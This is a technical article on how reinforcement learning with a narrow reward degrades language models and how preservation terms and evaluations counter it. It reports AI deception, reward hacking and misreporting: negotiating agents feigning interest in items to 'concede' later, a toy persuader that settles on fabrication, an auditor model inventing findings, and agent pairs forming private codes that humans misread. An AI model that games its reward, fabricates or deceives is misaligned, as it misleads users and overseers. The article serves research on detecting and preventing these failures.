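# Training a language model on a narrow reward without losing its general language ability

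## Why a narrow reward can damage a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and many other skills. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes something, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring text more likely. This can make the model much better at one measurable thing, such as winning a negotiation or changing a reader's mind. It can also badly damage the model's prose, because the score measures only that narrow goal and leaves out many of the model's other good properties.

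### Probabilities, policies and rewards

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the passage has probability 0.01. Over hundreds of tokens, the product becomes too small to work with easily, so practitioners add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum, which in this example is −0.693 − 1.609 − 2.303 = −4.605, is called the passage's log-probability. It is never above zero, and passages with values closer to zero are more likely.

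We call the model in training the *policy*, written π, because we treat it as a rule that gives each possible text a probability. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, began with a policy identical to an existing language model and kept a second copy frozen. This frozen copy, called the reference model, gives a fixed point from which to measure how far the policy has moved.

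The task reward is the score for the narrow goal, and sometimes a formula supplies it. Where only people can tell good text from bad, Ziegler and colleagues asked human labellers to pick the best of four candidate texts, then trained a separate reward model to predict those choices. The reward model could score two million texts during training, far more than the labellers could have read. The judge is the person or model that supplies the score.

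### What one training step does

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, boils the usual method down to one line. For a prompt x and a response y, it amounts to:

Δθ ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers it computes with. The right-hand factor is the direction to change them in to make response y more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the response was. The update makes the response more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Practitioners commonly subtract an average score to get Ψ, so even a passable response becomes less likely if it scores below average. Since all the probabilities must add up to one, making one response more likely lowers the total probability of the others.

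Training repeats this policy-gradient step thousands of times or more. Each step uses only texts that the current policy has just produced and their scores. If a model could do long division before training but the training prompts never call for it, the scores will not show that the model is getting worse at it.

To measure how far the policy has moved, researchers mostly use KL divergence. Take a model that can give only two answers, yes or no. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. For each answer, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's, then average the results using the policy's own probabilities:

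0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two distributions in the earlier calculation changes the result to 0.511. With the original order, the divergence is an average over what the policy writes now, so it becomes large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write.

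### The negotiating agents of 2017

The best-known early case, now dated, is *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which used small networks trained on only 5,808 short dialogues. Pairs of people, and later pairs of programs, divided a handful of books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other. Each side had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree.

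The researchers first trained a network to imitate the human negotiators. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they then used reinforcement learning. An agent negotiated with another model and received points for the result. If its score beat its running average, training made every word it had written more likely. Otherwise, training made those words less likely.

When both agents learned at once, their language diverged from human language. WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) reproduced a line that begins "Balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Fast Company's Co.Design that "there was no reward to sticking to English language", as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*.

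The published system included two fixes. Lewis and colleagues froze the partner, so that the learning agent always negotiated with a model that imitated humans, and they made one ordinary update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement-learning updates. Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, a post for general readers, says the purpose was to keep the algorithm from developing its own language. The fixes mostly worked. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86 on real human messages, and few of the people who later negotiated with the agents seemed to notice that they were talking to machines. Lewis and colleagues add that the rise does not necessarily mean worse English, since an agent that bargains differently will also say different things.

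### Three kinds of damage

The most obvious damage is unreadable text. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages of fiction in a way that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive. Without the penalty that normally kept the policy close to its starting point, it continued three different passages with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", surrounded by exclamation marks. The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. Adding a reward for varied output made the text more varied, but it was still nonsense.

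Far stronger models still show something similar, at least in the reasoning they write before an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a card puzzle from the model's reinforcement learning. In most of the long attempts near the end of training, the model began in ordinary language and slid into invented jargon, stray punctuation and emojis, usually returning to ordinary language shortly before it addressed a person. Anthropic calls its printed example extreme and does not identify a cause. The evidence on other models is weaker. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports frequent nonsense in the reasoning of R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a re-run of the R1 test through a different hosting company in which the average illegibility score was 2.30 instead of 4.30. Some of the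 nonsense may have come from how a host ran the model rather than from its training.

Text can also stay readable while its words change meaning, which is harder to catch because each sentence looks fine. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) found that a pair of translation models came to use "punk" for "child" as their task score rose. The negotiating agents showed a milder shift in the meaning of "Deal". Agents that combined reinforcement learning with planning ahead would open a message with agreement and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned that this opening tended to get an offer accepted, because people in the human dialogues rarely kept haggling after a message of agreement.

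The third kind of damage is forgetting. A model uses the same parameters for all its skills, so an update that improves persuasion can make arithmetic or translation worse, and someone who reads only the persuasive messages can't tell. The 2017 agents can't properly demonstrate this because they had only one task. The closest result is a gain with one partner that didn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score against the simulated partner from 5.4 to 7.1, but against humans, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%, and the average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3. Repeating the same demand every turn worked on the simulated partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

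### Two causes

The simpler cause is that the reward does not cover the language itself. In the negotiation game, the reward depended only on who got which items. Two agents that both update can settle on any code that lets them divide the balls, because English earns no more points than the code does. The language can therefore drift even if nothing pushes it in a particular direction. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one writer guesses that the mechanism Batra described also explains the odd phrasing in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model.

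The other cause is error in the learned reward model, which is reliable only on text resembling its training data. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, so a high score for a string of stray adverbs meant very little. Such errors do little harm until a policy is trained to maximize the score. Reinforcement learning then tries many texts and reinforces those that score well, including any whose scores are wildly inflated. The result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Ziegler and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping the policy close to the reference model. In some experiments, they also kept collecting human labels on the policy's latest text to help keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed.

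Gibberish gets as much reward as English when the reward doesn't measure language, and more when the judge mistakenly prefers it. A perfect judge of persuasion would eliminate those mistakes, but the reward would still not measure whether the model can do anything besides persuade.

### Adding terms to the objective

The standard remedy is to put what the task reward leaves out back into the objective:

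objective = average task reward + β₁ × P₁ + β₂ × P₂ + …

Each P is a preservation term, which is higher when some aspect of the model's language or skill stays intact. Each β is a weight that sets how much that term counts relative to the task. One common choice of P is the log-probability that a fixed language model assigns to the text, and another is the negative KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The 2017 agents' updates on human dialogues were in effect a preservation term, and the four-to-one schedule acted as its weight. If every β is zero, only the narrow reward remains, and if the weights are high enough, the model hardly learns the task.

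A preservation term does not correct a bad task reward. In one training run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the preservation term still pulled the policy towards natural language. The researchers had told their labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, in coherent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

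### A toy persuader

Suppose a model has to move a judge's belief and can send only three messages. The judge's score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far that belief moves.

| Message | Reference probability | Log-probability | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.5 |
| Fluent fabrication | 0.0999 | −2.304 | 0.8 |
| Gibberish that the judge overrates | 0.0001 | −9.210 | 1.0 |

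Before training, the policy equals the reference model and its average score is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.0999 × 0.8 + 0.0001 × 1.0 = 0.530. Training on the task reward alone adjusts the policy's probabilities to raise this average, which reaches its maximum of 1.0 only when all the probability is on gibberish. The best possible policy under this reward therefore sends gibberish every time, although the reference model would send it only once in ten thousand tries.

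The model is likely to learn the fabrication before it learns the gibberish. At the start, the gibberish almost never turns up in the samples, so it gets almost no reinforcement. The fabrication turns up about one time in ten and scores well above average. If the model has one adjustable number per message, the first step raises the fabrication's number more than five hundred times as much as the gibberish's. Honest argument, which scores slightly below average, starts to become less likely at once. The fabrication loses its advantage only when it makes up most of the samples and the average score has risen to about 0.8. Gibberish is then the only message still clearly above average. A long enough run ends in gibberish, but a short one could easily stop at the fabrication, and its output would read perfectly well.

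The same pattern appeared in real bargaining data. Lewis and colleagues observed that a deceptive message would tend to have low probability under their imitation model, because the people in the data were mostly honest, but could earn a high reward. Their trained agents learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could "concede" it later. In the toy example, the fabrication is 999 times as likely as the gibberish under the reference model, so a preservation term based on those probabilities will penalize the gibberish heavily and the fabrication much less.

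## Deciding what to preserve and how to measure it

The toy persuader's score keeps rising even as its output degrades into gibberish, so a practitioner needs to take other measurements, first on the starting model and then on copies of the policy saved during training.

These measurements are best chosen in advance, because some scores in a long list of tests will change by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, faced a version of this problem when measuring how further training changes a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to accept being shut down. A preliminary run covered seven tendencies, and two changed most clearly. He then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions. He also recommends a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, so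 any difference between them is noise.

### Likelihood, repetition and length

One of the checks that require the least compute is to measure the average log-probability per token of the policy's text under a second language model. Averaging keeps long texts from looking worse than short ones. The second model should not be used in training, because a policy rewarded for text to which a model assigns high probability will learn that model's quirks along with its grammar. The score will then rise whether the text has become more grammatical or just closer to those quirks.

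The perplexity figures for the 2017 negotiating agents measured how much probability the policy assigned to human text, whereas an outside model scores the policy's own output. A policy that answers everything with the same polite sentence would get an acceptable score from the outside model but would assign very low probability to most of what people write, so both numbers are worth recording.

Neither measures quality, and the outside model's score is especially misleading for repetitive text. Suppose ordinary prose averages −3 nats per token, and a policy writes one ordinary sentence twenty times. The first copy averages −3, the second perhaps −1, and the other eighteen −0.1 each, because the repetition is by then easy to predict. The whole text averages −0.29, a far better score than ordinary prose gets. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes how each occurrence of a phrase makes the next more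 probable, so the model settles into a loop of highly likely text.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that when a language model of the time always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the n-grams (runs of n tokens) in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) notes that the problem seems smaller in large language models, and finds that the share of repetitive words in the training data strongly affects it. But reinforcement learning that rewards likely text pushes the policy back towards the most probable continuations, so it makes sense to use the likelihood of human answers to the same prompts as the target, and to be suspicious of a policy that ends up below it or well above it.

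Repetition is easy to count. "The offer stands the offer stands" contains five two-word runs, of which two are repeats, so its repetition rate is 40%. Measuring each reply separately misses a policy that opens every reply with the same paragraph, since each reply looks fine by itself. Counting distinct words or phrases across a few hundred replies will catch that.

Response length should be tracked separately, including the share of responses that hit the maximum. A judge may score long answers higher, but the training procedure can also favour them. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) discusses a bias that arises when the training loss divides each response's contribution by its own length. Each token in a bad 1,000-token answer is then penalised a tenth as much as each token in an equally bad 100-token answer. The paper's fix is to divide by the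 total length of all responses to the same prompt, which gives every token equal weight.

### Coherence and meaning

Counting cannot show whether a paragraph makes sense, so someone eventually has to read the text. To evaluate a Norwegian model, Samuel and colleagues had five native speakers compare pairs of outputs and choose the more fluent one. The speakers preferred the model trained on its own text over one trained on machine-translated answers in 67.5% of comparisons. Samuel and colleagues define fluent text as natural, grammatical and easy to read, regardless of factual accuracy, so the toy persuader's fabrication can still be rated fully fluent.

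Human readers are slow, so most teams will want a model to do most of the rating. Kaplan points out that a rater's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, so a rater that scores everything half a point too high still measures the change correctly. This fails when the rater can't detect any of the change. In his experiments, most of the noise came from variation in the tested model's answers, so adding questions was a better use of resources than improving the rater.

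The rater should not be the judge that supplies the task reward, since the policy is already being trained to score well with that judge. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the policy learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. The realism of the investigations, which they tracked but did not separately optimize, rose from 4.6 to 14.0 in the best configuration. Rising scores on an unrewarded quality are better evidence than rising reward, although they can still mislead if that quality happens to correlate with the reward.

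Coherence ratings don't detect words whose meaning has changed. Detecting them requires comparing the intended meaning of a message with what an outsider understands. In the translation experiment where "punk" came to stand for "child", comparing the output with a human translation of the same sentence would reveal the change. In a negotiation, evaluators can ask a reader who never trained with the policy what a message offers, then check the answer against what the policy does next. If the policy's usual partner answers correctly and the new reader doesn't, the policy and its partner have probably developed a private code. The test works best when the answer isn't obvious from context, because otherwise a reader can guess correctly even when the words have changed meaning. It doesn't measure honesty, since a clearly worded lie would pass.

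### KL divergence, and on which prompts

Most training software already reports KL divergence from the reference model on the task prompts. Training is meant to change the model's outputs on these prompts, so some divergence is expected, and you can infer little from it about the model's other skills.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this precise. They show that KL divergence on the new task's prompts can stand in for forgetting only when the old and new tasks are sufficiently close. Divergence on the old task's prompts, by contrast, limits how much the model can have lost:

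change in average old-task score ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the largest possible gap between two scores, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token. D is computed as KL(old ‖ new) on text sampled from the old policy, so it becomes large when the new policy almost never generates what the old one would have.

For right-or-wrong scoring, B is 1. If responses run to 200 tokens and D is 0.0001 nats, the average score can have changed by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. At D = 0.01 the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. The formula is therefore useful only when the divergence is tiny. A large divergence doesn't prove damage, because the model may have changed only its style. Still, measuring divergence on a few hundred prompts covering tasks such as arithmetic, translation and code gives a useful warning of possible damage, without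 anyone having to grade the answers.

Samuel and colleagues warn that the common way to estimate KL divergence, which uses only the tokens the policy sampled, is very rough and sometimes gives a negative number, although true KL divergence is never negative. For the yes-or-no policy from earlier, the true divergence is 0.368, but a single "yes" gives an estimate of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 and a single "no" gives ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. The better method uses the probabilities of every possible next token at each step, and in this one-token example it returns 0.368 every time.

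### Benchmarks outside the task

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, is the most direct way to check whether the model has become worse at something. It should cover skills that users need but the training task doesn't exercise. Luo and colleagues warn against relying on old benchmarks, because a model's original training may have included closely related material, and such familiar skills may be easier to retain. They built their own test from image-and-text datasets released between May and October 2025, and checked that the starting model assigned fairly low probability to the answers.

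Averaging the benchmarks into one score loses most of the benefit of running several. If arithmetic falls by 20 points and nine other skills rise by 2 points each, the average falls by only 0.2 points, which looks like noise. The same problem occurred in Kaplan's preliminary run, where the overall score across seven tendencies did not move although two of them had shifted.

Whether the model reasons before answering can also affect how much damage a test detects. Kaplan fine-tuned a model capable of such reasoning on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share went above three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same model got steadily worse as the share grew. The model was trained to imitate written examples rather than by reinforcement learning, and the damage was to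 its behaviour rather than its skill, but testing in both modes takes little extra work.

### How much of a change is noise

Suppose a model answers 70% of 500 questions correctly. Those questions are a sample of all the questions someone could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this sampling error, for right-or-wrong questions:

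√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points

If two independent scores each have a standard error of 2.05 points, the standard error of their difference is √(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points. The difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or 5.7 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A drop from 70% to 66% would be too small.

The scores before and after training are not independent if both models answer the same questions, so we can compare the results on each question. Suppose the policy fails 30 questions that the reference model got right, gets 10 right that the reference model failed, and matches it on the other 460. The net loss is 20 questions, again 4 points, but the standard error of the paired difference is only about 1.25 points. The 95% interval for the loss runs from roughly 1.5 to 6.5 points. Because it excludes zero, the decline is unlikely to be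 sampling noise.

Pairing the two models' scores by question reduces noise because some questions are hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels when we subtract. The noise falls further when the models agree more on which questions are hard, and a policy that began as a copy of the reference model should agree with it closely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the ordinary standard error on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, at 4 points for a model with 50% accuracy, and at 1 to 2 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

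Collecting several answers to each question makes the score more precise, because a model that draws tokens at random may get a question right once and wrong the next time. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises against making the model less random just to get a steadier score, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

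Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026) presents software for these calculations and warns that two test scores for the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

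If a model is tested on twenty independent benchmarks and nothing has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will look significant at the 95% level. A surprising loss is therefore worth retesting on new questions. A report of "no significant loss" should also include the largest loss that the test could have missed.

### Comparing runs fairly

Practitioners usually try several training objectives to see which does the least damage. Comparing them after the same number of steps is often misleading, because some objectives raise the reward more slowly than others. Suppose that after 1,000 steps a run without a preservation term has a judge's score of 0.80 for persuasiveness and has lost 6 points on arithmetic, while a run with the term has a score of 0.65 and has lost 2 points. If the first run had lost only 1 point when it passed 0.65 at step 300, stopping it there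 would have given the same persuasiveness with less damage. The preservation term in this example mainly slowed learning.

A fair comparison of training objectives holds task reward equal. Better still, one can save checkpoints throughout each run and plot damage against reward. One objective is better than another wherever its curve shows less damage at the same reward. Luo and colleagues plot their results roughly this way, with improvement on new tasks on one axis and change on earlier tasks on the other. Each kind of damage needs its own curve, since the objective that best protects arithmetic may be bad for coherence.

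The reward on such a plot should come from a judge not used in training. Otherwise, a model that exploits a flaw in the training judge will appear to have learned the task better than it has. Repeating each run with different random seeds takes a lot of compute, but with only one run per objective it is hard to know whether the gap between two curves is due to chance.

### Finding which pressure caused a change

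These measurements can show that replies got longer or less honest, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues are mainly interested in misaligned traits, and want to remove the root cause instead of suppressing the symptom. They verified the framework empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines and models of different sizes.

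A much cruder method is to compare the average reward of texts with and without the trait. For the toy persuader's fabrications, this comparison clearly points to the judge as the cause. If replies are getting longer but long replies score no better than short ones to the same prompt, the judge is probably not the cause, and the length bias in the loss is a likely one. If long replies do score better, it may be because they contain more evidence. Comparing replies with equal evidence but different lengths would test this. The cause determines which remedy to try first, because changing the judge will not fix the loss function.

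| Symptom | Likely causes | First remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while coherence falls | The judge overrates broken text, or the reward leaves language out | Read the highest-scoring texts; go back to an earlier copy; add or strengthen a preservation term; correct the judge on recent outputs |
| Reward rises but an independent judge sees no improvement | Reward hacking | Have the judge compare pairs of outputs; include cases where the right answer is that there is nothing to report, as Rosu and Wang did |
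| Replies keep getting longer | The judge prefers length, or the loss goes easy on long bad answers | Compare scores at equal length; divide the loss by the total length of the group, as Samuel and colleagues do |
| Repeated tokens or phrases | A reward for likely text pays for loops, or the sampling settings favour them | Retest the reference model with the same settings; lower the weight on likelihood; penalize repetition directly |
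| Fluent text that outsiders misunderstand | The policy and its partner have changed the meaning of words together | Freeze the partner; test with new readers; train on some human dialogues |
| Benchmark loss with good text | Forgetting, or noise | Repeat the test with paired questions; measure KL divergence on prompts for the lost skill; mix practice on that skill into training |

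## Rewarding text that a language model finds likely

When coherence falls while the reward rises, the simplest preservation term to add is the language-modelling reward. It scores each message by its log-probability under a fixed language model, so the combined reward for a message y is:

R(y) = task reward of y + β × log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the fixed model assigns to the message. That model can be the reference model, or a separate one trained on whatever text the policy should resemble. Since a log-probability is never above zero, the term acts as a penalty, which is small for ordinary sentences and large for gibberish. Gibberish therefore needs a higher score from the judge to make up the difference.

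### The toy persuader under this reward

In the toy example, the judge's scores were 0.5 for the honest argument, 0.8 for the fabrication and 1.0 for the gibberish. If the reference model supplies the log-probabilities, the combined rewards at three different weights are:

| Message | β = 0.01 | β = 0.08 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 0.499 | 0.492 | 0.479 |
| Fluent fabrication | 0.777 | 0.616 | 0.339 |
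| Gibberish that the judge overrates | 0.908 | 0.263 | −0.842 |

The judge scores the gibberish 0.2 higher than the fabrication, but the gibberish's log-probability is 6.906 nats lower, so it has the highest total reward until β reaches 0.2/6.906, or about 0.029. The fabrication scores 0.3 higher than the honest argument, but its log-probability is 2.199 nats lower, so it has the highest total reward from there until β reaches about 0.136. Above that, the honest argument has the highest total reward.

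Someone who raises β only until the output reads well will probably stop in the middle range, where the persuader writes good English but still lies. At high values of β, the honest argument wins only because the reference model happens to make it nine times as likely as the fabrication. If both were equally likely, no value of β would make the honest argument win.

At any weight β, the best policy sends the same message every time. A policy's average reward is a weighted average of the three numbers in one column, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Changing β can change which message is best, but mixing in a second message lowers the average reward unless the two are exactly tied.

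*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument for reward maximization in general and calls the result distribution collapse. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring text. In practice, collapse is usually partial, and samples become less fluent and less varied. The paper lists reports of this from translation, summarization, story writing, dialogue and code. The language-modelling reward can't prevent collapse, because log p(y) only adds a fixed number to each text's score. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many texts, can prevent it, and the KL penalty includes one.

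### Adding up or averaging

Real messages are much longer than the toy example's log-probabilities suggest. If ordinary prose averages −3 nats per token, a 100-token argument totals −300 nats. At β = 0.08, that is a penalty of 24 points, while the judge's score only ranges from 0 to 1. A ten-token reply has a penalty of 2.4, so the policy gains far more by being brief than it could by being persuasive. A smaller β reduces the penalty, but each extra token still lowers the reward, however good the English.

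Machine translation researchers found the same bias when they searched for the most probable translation of a sentence. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) give the example of a German sentence with a 20-word English translation. At an average of −0.51 nats per word, the translation has a log-probability of −10.2, while the empty translation, which consists only of the end-of-sentence token, has a higher one of −9.41. When their search kept 512 candidates at every step, 52.5% of the German–English outputs were empty. Label smoothing, a training technique that stops a model from becoming too confident, explains part of this, but without it 43% were still empty. A task reward that depends on content would discourage empty messages, so a persuader is more likely to write very short messages than empty ones.

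The usual fix is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, as the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020) uses a variant, negative perplexity, which also averages over length but penalizes unlikely text much more steeply. An average log-probability of −3 nats per token gives a reward of about −20, and −5 gives about −148.

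Unfortunately, averaging encourages padding. In the earlier example of one sentence written twenty times, repetition improved the average from −3 nats per token to −0.29, although a summed reward would have penalized the twenty copies nearly twice as much as one. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) fed a model the same sentence repeatedly, and the probabilities of its tokens quickly levelled off close to 1. A policy with an averaged reward can therefore offset the low likelihood of an awkward argument by adding a few copies of any sentence.

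The same choice between sums and averages arises in current training of reasoning models. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines rewards of both kinds, but applies them to the probability of a known correct answer given the model's reasoning. Because that answer is fixed, the policy can't shorten or pad it to raise the reward.

Even among texts of equal length, a more likely text is not always better. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) recounts an experiment in which human ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell. The survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) reports that human text is much less probable than text found by searching for high probability. A policy that maximizes likelihood will produce generic text that is more probable than human writing.

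Capping the reward fixes much of this. *Keep it Simple* (2021), which trains a model to simplify paragraphs, compares the average log-probability of the output with that of the original paragraph. An output at least as likely as the original scores 1, so the model gains nothing by making it even more likely. For less likely outputs, the score falls linearly, reaching 0 when the output's average is 1.3 nats per token or more below the original's.

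*Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (2020) pairs a length-averaged likelihood reward with a separate one that falls as the share of immediately repeated words rises. Because "I don't know" is perfectly fluent, the paper relies on another reward, for agreement with a set of facts about the speaker, to discourage it. Each added reward addresses one way that poor text can score well, but it also adds a weight to tune.

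The practitioner can add the whole log-probability to the reward at the end of the text or give each token its own part as the policy writes it. Token-level rewards make it clearer which word was bad. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (2022) rewards each token, with weights of 2.0 for style, 1.0 for content and 0.5 for fluency, but uses the token's probability instead of its logarithm. This can reverse the length bias, because probabilities are never negative and every extra token raises the total if the training method simply adds them up.

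### The French–English–German game

Lee and colleagues established the language-modelling reward as a remedy for drift, using a game for two translation models. Agent A reads a French sentence and writes an English message. Agent B reads only the message and translates it into German. Each agent had first learned its half of the task from translated TED talks, so the messages were in English at the start, but "punk" came to mean "child" during the experiment.

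They then trained the pair on image captions that exist in all three languages. Agent B learned by ordinary imitation to give the correct German caption a high probability. Agent A learned by reinforcement learning, with this task reward:

R = log p_B(correct German | English message)

Nothing here refers to the correct English caption, which the researchers kept for evaluation. They tried two additions to the reward, separately and together:

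+ β_LM × log p_LM(English message)

+ β_G × log p_G(image | English message)

The first reward is the language-modelling reward, summed over each sentence. The second, which Lee and colleagues call grounding, uses a model that matches captions to pictures, and is higher when the message fits the picture that the French caption describes. They also tried giving the language-modelling reward word by word, which worked worse. They guess that such frequent rewards drew the policy away from optimizing the task reward, which comes only once per message.

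Nothing in training encouraged Agent A to end its messages, and it tended to repeat the same token. The researchers therefore capped each English message at the length of its French source. The cap also made the measurements easier to interpret, because padding alone lowers the score they used.

That score is BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. It measures the share of words in the translation that also occur in the human version, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares, with a deduction for translations that are too short. One human caption reads "a child sitting on a rock formation", and Agent A wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". Four of its eight words match, since the second "sitting" and the second "on" don't count. Two of its seven two-word runs match, and none of the longer ones do. BLEU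 counts only exact matches, so "kid" would have scored no better than "punk".

Before the game, Agent A's English scored 27.18 and the final German scored 16.30. With the task reward alone, the German rose to 24.51 and the English fell to 12.38. Most of the improvement in German didn't require any drift. When the researchers froze Agent A and trained only Agent B, the German reached 22.37 and the English didn't change. Letting Agent A's English drift raised the German score by about two more points and lowered the English score by nearly fifteen.

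The next table gives the results for each text collection on which they trained the scoring language model.

| Language model's training text | English | English, with grounding | German | German, with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language-modelling reward | 12.38 | 14.20 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| Wikipedia articles | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO image captions | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
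| Flickr30k image captions | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

The language-modelling reward recovered most of the lost English quality, and the German improved too. This is unusual, because a reward term meant to preserve language normally competes with the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two constraints narrow the range of languages the agents have to search through. Training the language model on captions worked better than training it on Wikipedia or on all three collections combined. This is a reason to score a persuader's messages with a model trained on good arguments rather than on whatever large corpus is available.

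Grounding raised the English score by 1.1 to 2.0 points in all five comparisons. Each figure is an average of three runs, which often differed by about as much. The researchers' significance test used only one run per method, so it doesn't account for this variation. I would put more weight on all five differences going the same way.

### Common words came back, but meanings did not

Lee and colleagues also counted how often Agent A used different words. Under the task reward alone, it used common words such as "the" and "to" too rarely, probably because they help a listener very little. Adding the language-modelling reward made common tokens too frequent, and on the captions the number of different tokens fell to 2,438, compared with 3,046 in the human versions. Quotation marks, which are frequent in many text collections but rare in captions, appeared at the ends of messages for no reason.

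When the human version of a sentence contained "to", the agent trained on the task alone also used it 22% of the time. The language-modelling reward raised this rate to 55%, but it barely changed the rate for nouns, from 38% to 39%, and lowered the rate for adjectives from 32% to 21%. Grounding brought the rates to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives.

This is to be expected, because the score doesn't take the French into account. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented code in which "democracy is a political system" means two elephants and a lion. A language model would rate that message highly. In their experiment, one model trained on the task alone wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human caption had "child". Such swaps were less frequent with the language-modelling reward, and the researchers saw none after also adding grounding. The likelihood score was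 slightly better without grounding, even though the English was further from the human captions.

### Early remedies for changed meaning

Several groups then looked for ways to keep words from losing their meanings. They used small networks and simple games, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, but the results distinguish problems that a likelihood score combines.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, had a speaker describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. The speaker began as an ordinary captioning model, and the researchers tested each version on human listeners as well as on the program it had trained with. On the harder pairs of scenes, the results were:

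| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reinforcement learning | 77% | 78% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 82% | 62% |
| With a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| With continued captioning practice, low weight | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioning model, learned choice among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |

Every method that changed the captioning model's parameters made it worse at communicating with people than it was before it played the game. The only clear gain came from freezing the model and training a separate component to choose among its captions. This approach works only if at least one of the frozen model's 20 captions is suitable, and Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to do poorly with a general language model, whose samples may have little to do with the task.

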